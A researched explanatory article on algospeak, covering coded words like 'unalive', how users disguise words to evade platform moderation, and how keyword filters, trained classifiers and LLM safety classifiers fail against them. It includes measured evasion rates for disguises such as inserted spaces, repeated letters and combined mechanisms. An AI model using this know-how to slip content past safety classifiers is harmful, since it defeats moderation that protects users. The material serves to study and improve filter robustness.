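# How online communities use coded words to evade safety filters, and what this means for classifier robustness

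## Filters, coded words and how detection is scored

Social media companies screen posts with software because users upload far more than human moderators can review. TikTok reported that it removed about 150 million videos between July and September 2024, and that automated systems had flagged about 120 million of them. Users who expect such software to penalize certain words often replace them. The best-known substitute in English is "unalive", which people use for "dead", "kill" or "suicide". Most viewers understand it at once, but a program that searches only for the word "kill" misses it.

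The verb "unalive" existed before people used it to get around moderation. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), a language blog post, dates it to a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool cannot bring himself to say "the k-word". It began to appear on TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society chose it as Euphemism of the Year for 2021. The linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, a radio program, that a mental health community on TikTok adopted it so that members could share their stories and resources.

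People use coded words to try to avoid several penalties. A platform can delete a post or ban the account. It can also hide search results. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returned nothing. A platform can show a post to fewer people, which users call shadow-banning when nobody has told them about it. It can also cut off advertising income, which is known as demonetization. When advertisers pulled out of YouTube in 2017, LGBTQ creators said the company had demonetized their videos for the word "gay" (Lorenz, 2022, *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*).

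Sources disagree about how far platforms act on single words. YouTube says it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok told BBC News the same (*The words you can't say on the internet*, 2025). All three say they suppress only content that breaks their published guidelines, and that they always notify the user. Ángel Díaz, a law lecturer whom Lorenz interviewed, said the sophisticated machine learning that platforms advertise is often just a list of words. The empty search page suggests that TikTok blocks some words in search, but it doesn't show whether TikTok also blocks them in posts.

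### Three kinds of filter

Suppose one user writes "the villain unalives his own guards" about a film, and another uses the same verb in a threat. Companies do not publish their filters, so this example illustrates how each type of filter works without testing any platform.

A keyword filter is a program that flags text containing any entry on a list of words or patterns. *FLAME* (2025), which describes a system for screening chatbot conversations, gives the rule as a formula:

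σ(r) = 1 if Σₙ χ(S(r, n), T) > 0, and 0 otherwise, for n = 1 to 3.

Here r is the message, S(r, n) is the set of n-word sequences in it, T is the list of banned sequences, and χ indicates an exact match between the two. The program first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "hurts" becomes "hurt". It flags the message if it finds at least one match. If the list contains "kill" but not "unalive", the filter allows both posts. Adding "unalive" to the list makes it flag both the film fan's post and the threat.

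A trained classifier is a model that learned from labeled examples to score text as violating a rule or not. In one of the simplest designs, logistic regression on word counts, training gives every word a weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

where xᵢ measures how prominent word i is in the post, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the program flags everything above it. If no training post contained "unalive", the word has no weight, and the score depends entirely on its neighbors. The threat may still score high if the rest of it resembles earlier threats.

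A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. The operator gives it a rule in ordinary prose and the post, and it generates a verdict. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the model is prompted to rate the user's message "safe" or "unsafe", do the same for the AI assistant's response if there is one, and list the categories that apply. Operators can write their own policy or supply a list of categories, and can switch on a reasoning step before the verdict. Safety classifiers like this one, which screen posts or an AI model's inputs and outputs for harm, are now often large language models. If a model was trained on a large share of the web, its training data probably contains many uses of "unalive", and the model can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the film from the threat.

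Firoozfar and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. GPT-5.4, with four worked examples in its prompt and no further guidance, classified 78.5% of the posts correctly. The better of two trained classifiers got 68.4% right. But the task was to detect coded language, which a post can contain without breaking any rule.

Filters also differ in what they are designed to detect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits the filters that clean training text for language models and the safety classifiers that guard finished models. Its sample included 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and three safety classifiers each judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. These counts don't simply measure harm that the cruder filters missed, because more than two thirds of Llama-Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or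 privacy, which the filters were not designed to detect.

### Coded words, euphemisms and slang

A coded word is a word, spelling, emoji or phrase that people use in place of a plainer one so that insiders understand it but a filter or outsider misses it. A lexical variant is a coded word that changes the spelling of a moderated word or hashtag but keeps its meaning, as in "Le$bian".

Algospeak is coded words that people adopt to avoid real or imagined penalties from automated moderation. In August 2025, for example, thousands of Americans posted about protests against immigration raids as though they were attending a "music festival", but Aleksic, cited by BBC News, found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests.

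A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning for an in-group. For example, the number 161 stands for "AFA", or Anti-Fascist Action, because A is the first letter of the alphabet and F is the sixth. People use dog whistles to keep outsiders from noticing the second meaning, or at least to be able to deny that they meant it. People use euphemisms to soften a subject, and they expect every listener to understand, as when someone says that a relative "passed away". Slang marks its speakers as members of a group, and although it may exclude outsiders, the speakers seldom need it to.

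Older secret languages, such as thieves' cant in England and Polari, which British gay men spoke, hid their users' meaning from other people within earshot. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) argue that algospeak reverses this, since its users want to reach as many people as possible and hide their meaning only from the machine. They borrow the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between addressees, whom a speaker means to reach, and bystanders, who happen to overhear, with a moderation program as the bystander in algospeak.

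The reversal is not complete. In *Among the New Words*, Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) see algospeak as closer to the older secret languages, because marginalized groups produce much of it and it does exclude some people. Their examples include drug terms, whose users worry about the police as much as the platform. So whether a coded word excludes machines, people or both depends on who is using it and what they fear.

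Words also move between these categories. "Unalive" was a cartoon joke, then algospeak, and is now partly a euphemism. Aleksic has heard from middle school teachers whose pupils hand in essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself", where there is no filter to get past. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, describe a similar change on TikTok itself, where creators now disguise words to be funny, make a social comment or show their political views, even when the words are at little risk of removal. A count of coded words therefore doesn't measure attempts at evasion, let alone harmful posts. Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook that renamed themselves "dance party" to escape notice used the same kind of substitution as people in distress who write "unalive" to ask for help.

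### From leetspeak to algospeak

People disguised words from software well before social media. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols (H4X0R for "hacker"), began on the dial-up bulletin board systems of the 1980s. The Quint's *Algospeak the simplest way to bypass algorithms on social media* says users probably developed it to get past text filters that blocked certain topics, though this is a theory rather than a documented fact. The name comes from "elite", a status that gave some users access to restricted folders and chat rooms, so leetspeak also signaled membership. People later used it to get past word filters in forums and online games.

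On those boards, a filter typically blocked or altered a message, but on platforms with recommendation systems, using the wrong word could lose a creator most of their audience. TikTok distributes videos mainly through its "For You" page, which an algorithm fills, and Lorenz points out that even a creator with many followers can't be sure those followers will see a given video. Creators therefore avoided words that the algorithm disfavored or that they believed it disfavored. During the pandemic, for example, people on TikTok called it the "panini".

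The term "algospeak", from "algorithm" and "speak", appears to date from 2021. Lorenz's April 2022 *Washington Post* article made it widely known. Aleksic's 2025 book *Algospeak* extends the term to any language change that digital platforms cause, which is too broad for judging filters.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a filter by running it on posts that people have already labeled. For example, a set of 1,000 posts might include 100 that break a rule. If a keyword filter flags 80 posts and 60 of them are violations, the other 20 are false alarms, or acceptable posts flagged by mistake.

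Recall is the share of violating items that a filter catches, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the rule, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A filter that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 would be 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the filter classifies correctly, is less useful when violations are uncommon. The keyword filter has an accuracy of 94%, but a filter that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

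Suppose half of the people whose posts the filter caught switch to a new coded word, and the operator then adds that word to the list. The word also has an innocent meaning, and 40 acceptable posts contain it.

| Situation | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Half switch to a new word | 30 | 70 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
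| Operator adds the new word | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The switch lowers precision as well as recall, because the same false alarms are now a larger share of what the filter flags. Updating the list restores recall but adds 40 false alarms. On a real platform, violations are usually much rarer than one post in ten, which lowers precision further.

Real systems show the same trade-off. Firoozfar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark the exact words that carried a hidden meaning. Adding a description of the ways people disguise words raised recall from 0.48 to 0.62 but lowered precision from 0.79 to 0.71, and F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66. They suggest this approach could suit a first screening stage, but warn against using it as an automatic moderation rule.

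Many papers report macro-F1, which is easy to mistake for the figure above. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding violations and one for finding acceptable posts. The original keyword filter scores 0.67 on violations and 0.97 on acceptable posts, so its macro-F1 is 0.82, even though it misses 40 in 100 violations.

### What "outpacing" could mean

Evan Greer, the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Lorenz that trying to stamp out specific words does not work, because people who organize real harm are good at getting around the systems. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch compared it to whack-a-mole. Many people now take it for granted that communities outpace filters, but the claim could mean at least three things:

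- New words appear faster than filters learn them. Testing this takes two dates for each word: when people began to use it, and when the filter began to catch it.
- Harmful posts stay up longer. The measure is the time a post spends online, or the number of views it collects, before the platform removes it.
- A community keeps its reach. Here the evidence is the size of its audience and membership before and after enforcement.

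These outcomes can differ for the same post. Moderators may remove a post within the hour because a user reported it, even if the filter recognizes none of its words. A post can also stay up but confuse its audience. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, began to call Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok took down several of his videos, and told BBC News that much of the audience would not know whom he meant. By contrast, Aleksic says the "music festival" posts drew more engagement than plain posts about the protests because viewers enjoyed being in on the code.

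"Unalive" is weak evidence for any of the three. People were still using it in November 2025, almost five years after it reached TikTok, even though adding it to a keyword filter would catch it. BBC News asks why TikTok hasn't suppressed the word by now if it really wants to limit videos about murder. Most likely, TikTok has not tried to suppress it.

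## How words are disguised and where filters fail

A single entry on a list of banned words would catch "unalive", but other disguises require more than a new entry. A text filter works in up to four stages. It standardizes the characters, for example by turning "1" back into "i", and then splits the text into units called tokens. Next, it looks up each token, either on a list of banned words or in a table of numbers that represent how people use it. If the filter contains a language model, it then interprets each token in the context of the others. A disguise survives any stage that lacks the information a human reader would use to decode it.

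### Eleven mechanisms

Firoozfar and colleagues classified coded words by how the writer hides the meaning and how the reader recovers it, regardless of topic or the writer's motive. A disguised drug name and a disguised slur belong to the same class if both are made by swapping letters, so a word's class doesn't indicate whether a post is harmful.

To build the classes, the researchers took candidate categories from six earlier schemes and from fields such as semiotics and cryptography, then tested them on 300 posts. Some expressions fit none of the categories, including ciphers and harmless phrases that share their initials with a banned phrase. The researchers added classes for these, checked them against the literature and merged overlapping classes. They stopped when a new set of 300 posts required no more classes. The final scheme has 11 classes and 33 narrower mechanisms, and an expression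 can belong to more than one class.

Two annotators applied the scheme to the 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Their agreement on classes was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Firoozfar and colleagues do not group the classes any further, but they fall roughly into five sets according to what a reader needs:

| What the reader needs | Classes | Labels | Example |
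|---|---|---|---|
| Eyesight | Orthographic transformation (altered letters); pictorial and symbolic encoding (emoji and other signs) | 319 (18%) | "V1agra" |
| Sound | Phonetic substitution | 365 (21%) | "not see" for "Nazi" |
| A rule | Formal encoding systems (ciphers and similar); morpho-lexical encoding (new words built from familiar parts) | 206 (12%) | "161" for "AFA" |
| A learned convention | Formal compression (initials and shortened words); conventional sign reassignment (a new meaning for an existing word or number) | 576 (33%) | "accountant" for a sex worker |
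| Background knowledge | Referential alias encoding (nicknames for people or companies); semantic circumlocution (describing without naming); metaphorical and metonymic encoding; cross-linguistic transformation (another language or script) | 271 (16%) | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos |

Some classes straddle two sets. An emoji, for instance, can depict a thing, or its name can sound like the word it replaces.

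Altered letters account for only 228 of the 1,737 labels, or 13%, so a filter that only repairs spelling would miss most of the disguises in this sample. These shares don't show how common each mechanism is on the two platforms, because the researchers picked many of the posts for containing likely coded words.

### Normalization

The first stage, called normalization, replaces unusual characters with standard ones. For example, *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes an abuse detector for game chat that converts the digits and symbols of leetspeak into letters before computing any statistics.

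The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) defines a broader method, meant mainly for spotting fake user names and web addresses. A program separates accents from letters, deletes characters that are normally invisible, and replaces every remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group. The result is the string's "skeleton". Two strings X and Y count as confusable if

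skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

If someone writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", its skeleton is the same as that of the ordinary word.

This works well against altered letters because of how the spellings multiply. Suppose three letters in a word each have one possible substitute. The word then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 spellings. In general, the number of spellings is the product of the options for each letter. Brian Hayes retells a larger example in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007). The web author Rob Cockerham counted 3 ways to write the V, 12 for the I, 17 for each A, 2 for the G and 3 for the R, including the normal letters:

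3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings.

A keyword filter without normalization would need 62,424 entries for that one word. A normalizer needs a rule for each unusual character, and the number of rules is a sum rather than a product:

(3 − 1) + (12 − 1) + (17 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 32 rules.

If spammers found an eighteenth way to write "A", the number of possible spellings would rise by 7,560, but the filter would need only one more rule. Cockerham also allowed any character between the letters, which brought the total to about 6 × 10²⁰, though Hayes points out that most of those strings would be unreadable.

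Real spammers used few of these possibilities. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of the word. Plain spellings were by far the most common, and Hayes's own spam filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder regardless of spelling.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much normalization helps a modern classifier, in their case one for Polish. They disguised 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's decisions changed:

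| Disguise | Decisions changed, no normalization | Decisions changed, with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The researchers did not restore missing accents, because a program would have to guess where they belonged. They also warn that the test is partly circular, because their normalizer reverses alterations they made themselves. People who can see which posts get through might find alterations the normalizer doesn't cover.

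Platforms haven't always applied even simple rules. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) reports that searching TikTok for "incel" brought up a page about the community guidelines instead of results, but changing one letter brought up videos. An altered Spanish search term led to content with more than 8 million views. TikTok may have fixed this since, and the test concerned search rather than the removal of posts.

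Normalization can also go wrong, because one character can resemble several letters. The game-chat system turns "1" into "i", which recovers "Viagra" from "V1agra". Unicode's table turns "1" into a lowercase L, which gives "Vlagra" and no match. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counted about 6,565 characters in that table and found 31 that another standard Unicode method converts differently. A filter could treat "1", "i" and "l" as the same character, but it would then mistake some innocent words for banned ones. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that its test can be too inclusive.

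Normalization can't resolve reassigned words, such as "accountant" used to mean a sex worker. "V1agra" has hardly any use except as a disguise, so converting it to "Viagra" does little harm. But "accountant" is spelled the same whether the writer means a sex worker or a bookkeeper. A normalizer processes only the letters, so if it replaces the word with its coded meaning, it does so for every bookkeeper as well. More or better rules won't help, because the information that separates the two uses isn't in the word.

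Disguises based on sound are somewhere in between. A program could convert text to pronunciation and match "not see" to "Nazi", but it would also find a match in "I could not see the stage".

### Tokens

The second stage splits the text into tokens. Early spam filters mostly used whole words, and Hayes noted that such a filter might read "V i a g r a" as six separate tokens, none of them suspicious. Language models generally use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and break rare ones into shorter pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If a writer changes one letter, the tokenizer may produce an entirely different set of pieces, even though the word looks almost the same to a person.

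Disguises that disrupt the boundaries between tokens seem to cause the most errors. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on disguised Korean text misclassified 27% of examples with sound-based changes, 29% with look-alike characters, 35% with changes to spacing and syllable structure, and 36% with inserted symbols and emoji. In the Polish results, inserted spaces and repeated letters also changed more decisions than look-alike letters did. However, Górski and colleagues had trained their classifier on look-alikes and leetspeak but not on inserted spaces or repeated letters, which may account for much of the difference.

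One remedy is to do without a fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues rebuilt Google's widely used comment-scoring service around a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022). At each position, the model scores the usefulness of block sizes from one to four bytes and blends the blocks according to those scores. It therefore learns how to divide text, and a misspelled word still shares most of its bytes with the original. The new model outperformed the older ones on average across 12 languages, but a conventional model with a vocabulary built from online comments scored slightly higher on English comments. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

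Another approach is to encode how a word looks. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) describes a system for finding typed keywords in recorded speech. The system draws the keyword as an image and encodes the image, so letters that look alike get similar encodings even if the computer stores them as unrelated characters.

Token length can also reveal disguised text. A tokenizer cuts unusual strings into short pieces, so the average number of characters per token changes when people write in leetspeak. *Broken-Token* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with disguised versions and found t-statistics of about 600 for leetspeak with two different tokenizers. The averages clearly differ, but t-statistics grow with sample size, so these values don't show how many individual prompts a filter would classify correctly. Altering one word in a long caption would also shift the average much less than disguising a whole prompt.

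Accidental errors also break tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) tests tokenizers on ordinary noise such as slips to a neighboring key, missing spaces and scanning errors that turn "O" into "0" or "I" into "1". Both substitutions are also common in leetspeak. A broken token is a reason to look more closely at a post, but not proof that someone meant to hide anything.

The filter misses "accountant" because it is a common word that the tokenizer handles normally.

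### Matching and embedding

A keyword filter compares the tokens with a list of banned terms. A neural classifier looks up each token's embedding, a set of numbers the model learned from how the token was used in its training text. Tokens used in similar ways get similar numbers, so the classifier can often recognize a synonym that is missing from a keyword list.

Altered spellings weaken this advantage. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) explains that a small change to a word's characters can change its embedding greatly and unpredictably. The researchers trained a repair model to predict the original words from damaged ones, using the surrounding words as clues. This approach requires anticipating the kinds of damage, which the researchers consider acceptable because only a limited range of changes leaves a word readable.

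A repair model can't decode a coded word whose spelling hasn't been changed. The embedding of "accountant" reflects offices, taxes and audits, because people usually write about those things when they use the word. "The bald billionaire" is harder still to decode, since no single word in it is an alias for Jeff Bezos. A cipher produces strings with uninformative embeddings, but a program that tries the right rule recovers the original exactly.

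### Context

Large language models and many smaller classifiers adjust each token's initial embedding according to the tokens around it, so "accountant" can be represented by different numbers in different posts. If the rest of a post makes no sense for a bookkeeper, the mismatch is a clue that the word is coded. The post "long day, accountant life" contains no such mismatch, and a human moderator would also have difficulty interpreting it without looking at the account or the replies.

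To interpret aliases and indirect descriptions, the model also needs facts about the world. Its training text probably includes many descriptions of Jeff Bezos, but may not include a nickname that 200 members of a private group use for a local dealer. The hardest cases are what Firoozfar and colleagues call strategic vagueness, where the writer says something like "that kind of content" and relies on the audience to know what it means. The meaning may depend on an earlier post or that day's news, which a filter that receives one post at a time doesn't have access to.

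### Combined mechanisms

Firoozfar and colleagues report that 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions in their data (14.8%) combine mechanisms from two or more classes. The real share may be somewhat higher. The counts for the eleven classes also add up to 1,737, so the total may include an expression once for each class it belongs to. If so, there were at most 1,480 separate expressions, and at least 17% of them were combinations.

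The number 161 is one of these, because the reader has to turn the digits into letters and then recognize the initials. The game-chat normalizer would apply the wrong rule and produce "i6i".

Communities can keep producing new coded words without inventing new techniques, because they can combine existing ones. The 11 classes allow 55 different pairs and the 33 narrower mechanisms allow 528, though not every pair would make a usable word. A keyword filter needs an update for each new string, whether or not the technique is new. A filter that can reverse each technique separately has some chance of decoding a combination the first time it appears, although the Polish test suggests that combinations are harder to handle. In that test, even with normalization, the heavy combination changed 7.8% of decisions, more than twice as many as any single disguise.

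Knowing how people disguise words helps with filtering some techniques more than others. To handle letter swaps, a filter needs little more than a list of the swaps. Giving an ordinary word a new meaning is an equally familiar technique, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone predict which word people will pick next or what they will use it to mean. Someone has to learn each pairing of word and meaning separately, so a filter can miss a coded word entirely even when the technique behind it is well known.

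The study does not date the expressions, so its data can't show whether combinations are becoming more common. Most expressions use a single class. Firoozfar and colleagues also expect new mechanisms to appear, but their procedure has no step for adding one after the taxonomy is in use.

### Images, sound and emoji

All of these figures come from text. For TikTok, the annotators had the captions but not the videos.

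Emoji are partly an exception. Computers store them as characters, so they pass through the tokenizer like other text. Readers may interpret them as pictures, as the sound of their names, or as an instruction to read the neighboring letters backward. One TikTok creator replaced "porn star" with three emoji, each working by a different mechanism. A table of look-alike characters covers at most the emoji that are read as pictures.

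Pictures and sound bypass text filters. Spammers were already putting whole messages into images by 2007, as Hayes noted in American Scientist. Short videos make this more complicated, because their meaning can depend on several elements together. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) describe one example in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*. The video shows an empty bowl while a slow song plays with lyrics about wanting a perfect body. The word "breakfast" appears on the screen, and the caption has one hashtag, "#3D", which some people use as code for "ED", or eating disorder. Each element is harmless by itself, but people who know the community recognize the message at once.

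The hashtag "#3D" is another example of the limits of normalization. A platform can block an altered spelling that has no other use, but blocking "#3D" would also hide posts about three-dimensional modeling. A rule that turns "3" into "e" would decode the tag correctly, but it would also change "3D" to "ed" in posts about modeling.

To screen such a video, a platform first has to transcribe the speech and lyrics, read the text on the screen and identify the objects. Even if all of that works, a classifier that adds up a separate weight for each element will find almost nothing, because each weight is close to zero. To catch the video, a classifier has to learn that the combination matters, which requires labeled examples of whole videos.

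Shaveet and colleagues propose to collect these continuously and are building a prototype. People who have come across the material while recovering from an eating disorder would interpret the references, and clinicians would then judge whether the decoded message promotes harmful behavior, since neither group could label the videos reliably alone. Shaveet and colleagues explain why text filters fall short, but they haven't tested a detector or measured how many such videos platforms miss.

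## How communities invent coded words and spread them

A filter can't look up a new meaning until a community has settled on one. On social media this usually happens without any plan, in roughly seven steps:

1. A platform removes a video or shows it to fewer people, or a rumor spreads that it does.
2. The creator guesses which word caused the penalty.
3. The creator replaces that word or changes its spelling.
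4. Other creators see the substitute and copy it.
5. People outside the original community pick it up, including some who have never had a post removed.
6. Journalists, moderators and the platform's software come to recognize it.
7. Creators replace it, or keep it for reasons unrelated to filters.

Many words never get past the fourth step. Most mistakes happen at the second step, because platforms rarely explain their decisions in detail. Alex Pearlman, the comedian who says "the Island Man", told BBC News that TikTok doesn't point out which sentence broke its rules.

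### What creators think the filter does

In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used algospeak. The researchers had collected 70 coded words from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for each one, and written to 198 people who had used them in videos. The 19 who took part had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their videos covered topics including sex education, LGBTQ life, comedy and books.

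All 19 creators believed that software checked each video before it went public, which matches TikTok's own description. Nine had tried to work out TikTok's rules by trial and error. Others read the community guidelines or watched what fellow creators avoided. Sixteen concluded that the software searched for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text. Seven suspected that it also scanned the audio, and five thought it misjudged images.

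These beliefs determined what creators disguised. Those who thought TikTok checked only text wrote a coded word on the screen but said the ordinary word aloud. Some who suspected audio scanning whispered the word or used a coded one in speech as well. A few added the words "fake body" to videos that showed bare skin, hoping the software would treat the caption as evidence against nudity.

Most participants started by altering a single word. Twelve noticed that TikTok seemed to detect substitutes after a while, and several found that altered spellings stopped working sooner than new words. One said people had switched from "s3x" to "seggs" because TikTok could detect "s3x", and a sex educator expected it to detect "seggs" eventually too. Still, 14 considered algospeak effective.

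Sixteen creators complained that TikTok removed harmless videos while leaving harmful ones up, and nine said the software ignored context. For example, a creator who teaches about sexual assault wrote the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed it for harassment. The creator said such content stayed up when the word was disguised. Nine believed moderation was biased against groups they belonged to or supported, such as Black, LGBTQ and disabled people.

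The interviews are better evidence of what creators believe than of what TikTok does. The researchers recruited only people who already used algospeak, and they relied on the creators' own accounts of each removal. A creator who disguises a word and whose next video stays up can't tell whether it would have stayed up with the plain word. Twelve of the 19 creators suspected that other users reported their videos without good reason, and changing a word would not stop that. One creator talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the word.

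In the search for participants, three of the 70 coded words returned no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's guidelines or a crisis hotline. Two of the three referred to suicide, but a search for "unalive" still returned videos. By mid-2022, then, TikTok had blocked searches for some coded words for suicide, but not for the best-known one.

### How a substitute catches on

Calhoun and Fawcett call the practice linguistic self-censorship. They compare its effect to that of an avoidance register, a special vocabulary speakers use around taboo people or subjects. TikTok creators most often censor words about race, gender and sexuality. Calhoun told Yates in an interview (*How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, 2024) that people of all backgrounds censored themselves, but those who expressed the most fear came mainly from marginalized groups. No public statistics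 show whether TikTok removes more of these groups' posts.

Some coded words spread because of an accident. Someone wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature pronounced it "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple posted a video with the mispronunciation, and other lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves. The name became a joke and a sign of membership, whether or not it still helped anyone avoid a filter.

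A community can also share a rule instead of a word. Many creators believe TikTok penalizes talk about race, so they replace "white" with the name or emoji of something white, such as a tooth or a blank document. Calhoun told Yates that the possibilities seem endless. Someone who knows the rule can often understand a new substitute on first sight, so the writer doesn't have to wait for it to catch on.

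Creators also disguise words that nobody has penalized. Hughes and colleagues explain that because platforms publish no list of penalized words, people avoid related subjects too, just in case. Others want privacy. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that some users disguise words so that only certain people will understand them.

Outsiders may adopt only some of a community's techniques. The TikTok team at Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, disguises words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, and Erika Marzano, who works on audience development there, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the team avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language, culture or group.

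A false rumor can change people's behavior in ways that make it look true. According to Aleksic, the extra popularity of the "music festival" posts convinced people that platforms were censoring news of the protests. BBC News says researchers call this the "algorithmic imaginary," in which people act on their beliefs about an algorithm and so change what it promotes, even if the beliefs were wrong.

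Most such words are niche or fade quickly, but a few outlast their original purpose. "Accountant" meant a sex worker before TikTok existed, and it spread to new communities through TikTok. Aleksic told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture used "unalive" in 2024, writing that Kurt Cobain had "unalived himself" at 27.

### Which words platforms penalize

Some of the penalties are real. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that TikTok was restricting hashtags such as "gay" and "transgender" in Russian, Arabic and other languages. TikTok admitted doing so, according to PinkNews' *TikTok admits it enacted a ‘shadow-ban’ censoring several LGBT+ hashtags* (2020).

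In March 2022, journalists from German public broadcasters tried to post 100 words and phrases from several TikTok accounts. Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022) reports that 19 did not appear in at least three attempts, and that TikTok unblocked some after the journalists asked about them. The affected posts were mainly comments, and the words included "sex", "gay" and "Auschwitz", according to Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments*. TikTok acknowledged mistakes and confirmed that it filtered automatically. This is hard to reconcile with its 2025 denial that it restricts particular words, unless it has changed its system or the denial did not cover comments.

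Some of YouTube's published advertising rules concern words. YouTube's *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates* shows that from November 2022, a video could lose its ads for swearing in the first seven seconds. YouTube relaxed this rule in 2023 and again in July 2025. Since June 2020, it has also limited or removed ads on videos with a deliberately misspelled swear word in the title or thumbnail, so disguising the word there doesn't protect the ads.

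YouTube's advertising rules for sensitive subjects depend on how a video treats them. In September 2023, YouTube allowed full advertising on non-graphic discussions of abortion and adult sexual abuse. It loosened the rules again in January 2026, and Jamaica Gleaner's *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026) lists suicide and self-harm among the subjects that became eligible. A creator who says "unalive" to protect advertising income may therefore be avoiding a penalty that the written rules no longer impose.

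Other penalties have little to do with vocabulary. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ. The company said at the time that this was a blunt measure against bullying and was no longer in place, according to BBC News. Meta openly reduced the spread of political content between 2023 and 2025, and a coded word might have helped a post there by keeping the software from identifying the post as political.

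People can also mistake a technical fault for a penalty. In January 2026, days after TikTok's US business changed owners, many users could not send the word "Epstein" in direct messages. TikTok told NPR (2026) that it had no rule against the name and was investigating the problem. The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts* attributed the problem to a wider service failure. By then, the governor of California had announced an inquiry.

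View counts are an equally poor guide. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common reason users concluded they had been shadow-banned, at 44%. Ibrahim and Girmay tested a similar inference on a large scale. In April 2026 they recorded every hour the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took opposing sides on immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine.

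The difference in views per follower between the two sides disappeared when Ibrahim and Girmay reduced each account to a single value. Treating the 556,946 hourly readings as independent had made one side appear to receive fewer views per follower (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰), even though two readings of the same video an hour apart are nearly the same measurement. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

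The study's results rule out moderate or large suppression based on political side on the Trump and Israel/Palestine topics among these accounts. The study had too few videos about immigration enforcement to support a conclusion on that topic. Because it compared accounts, it can't show whether a particular word reduces a post's reach. Testing that for "unalive" would require posting pairs of otherwise identical videos from comparable accounts, with "suicide" in one and "unalive" in the other.

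### The dispute over "unalive"

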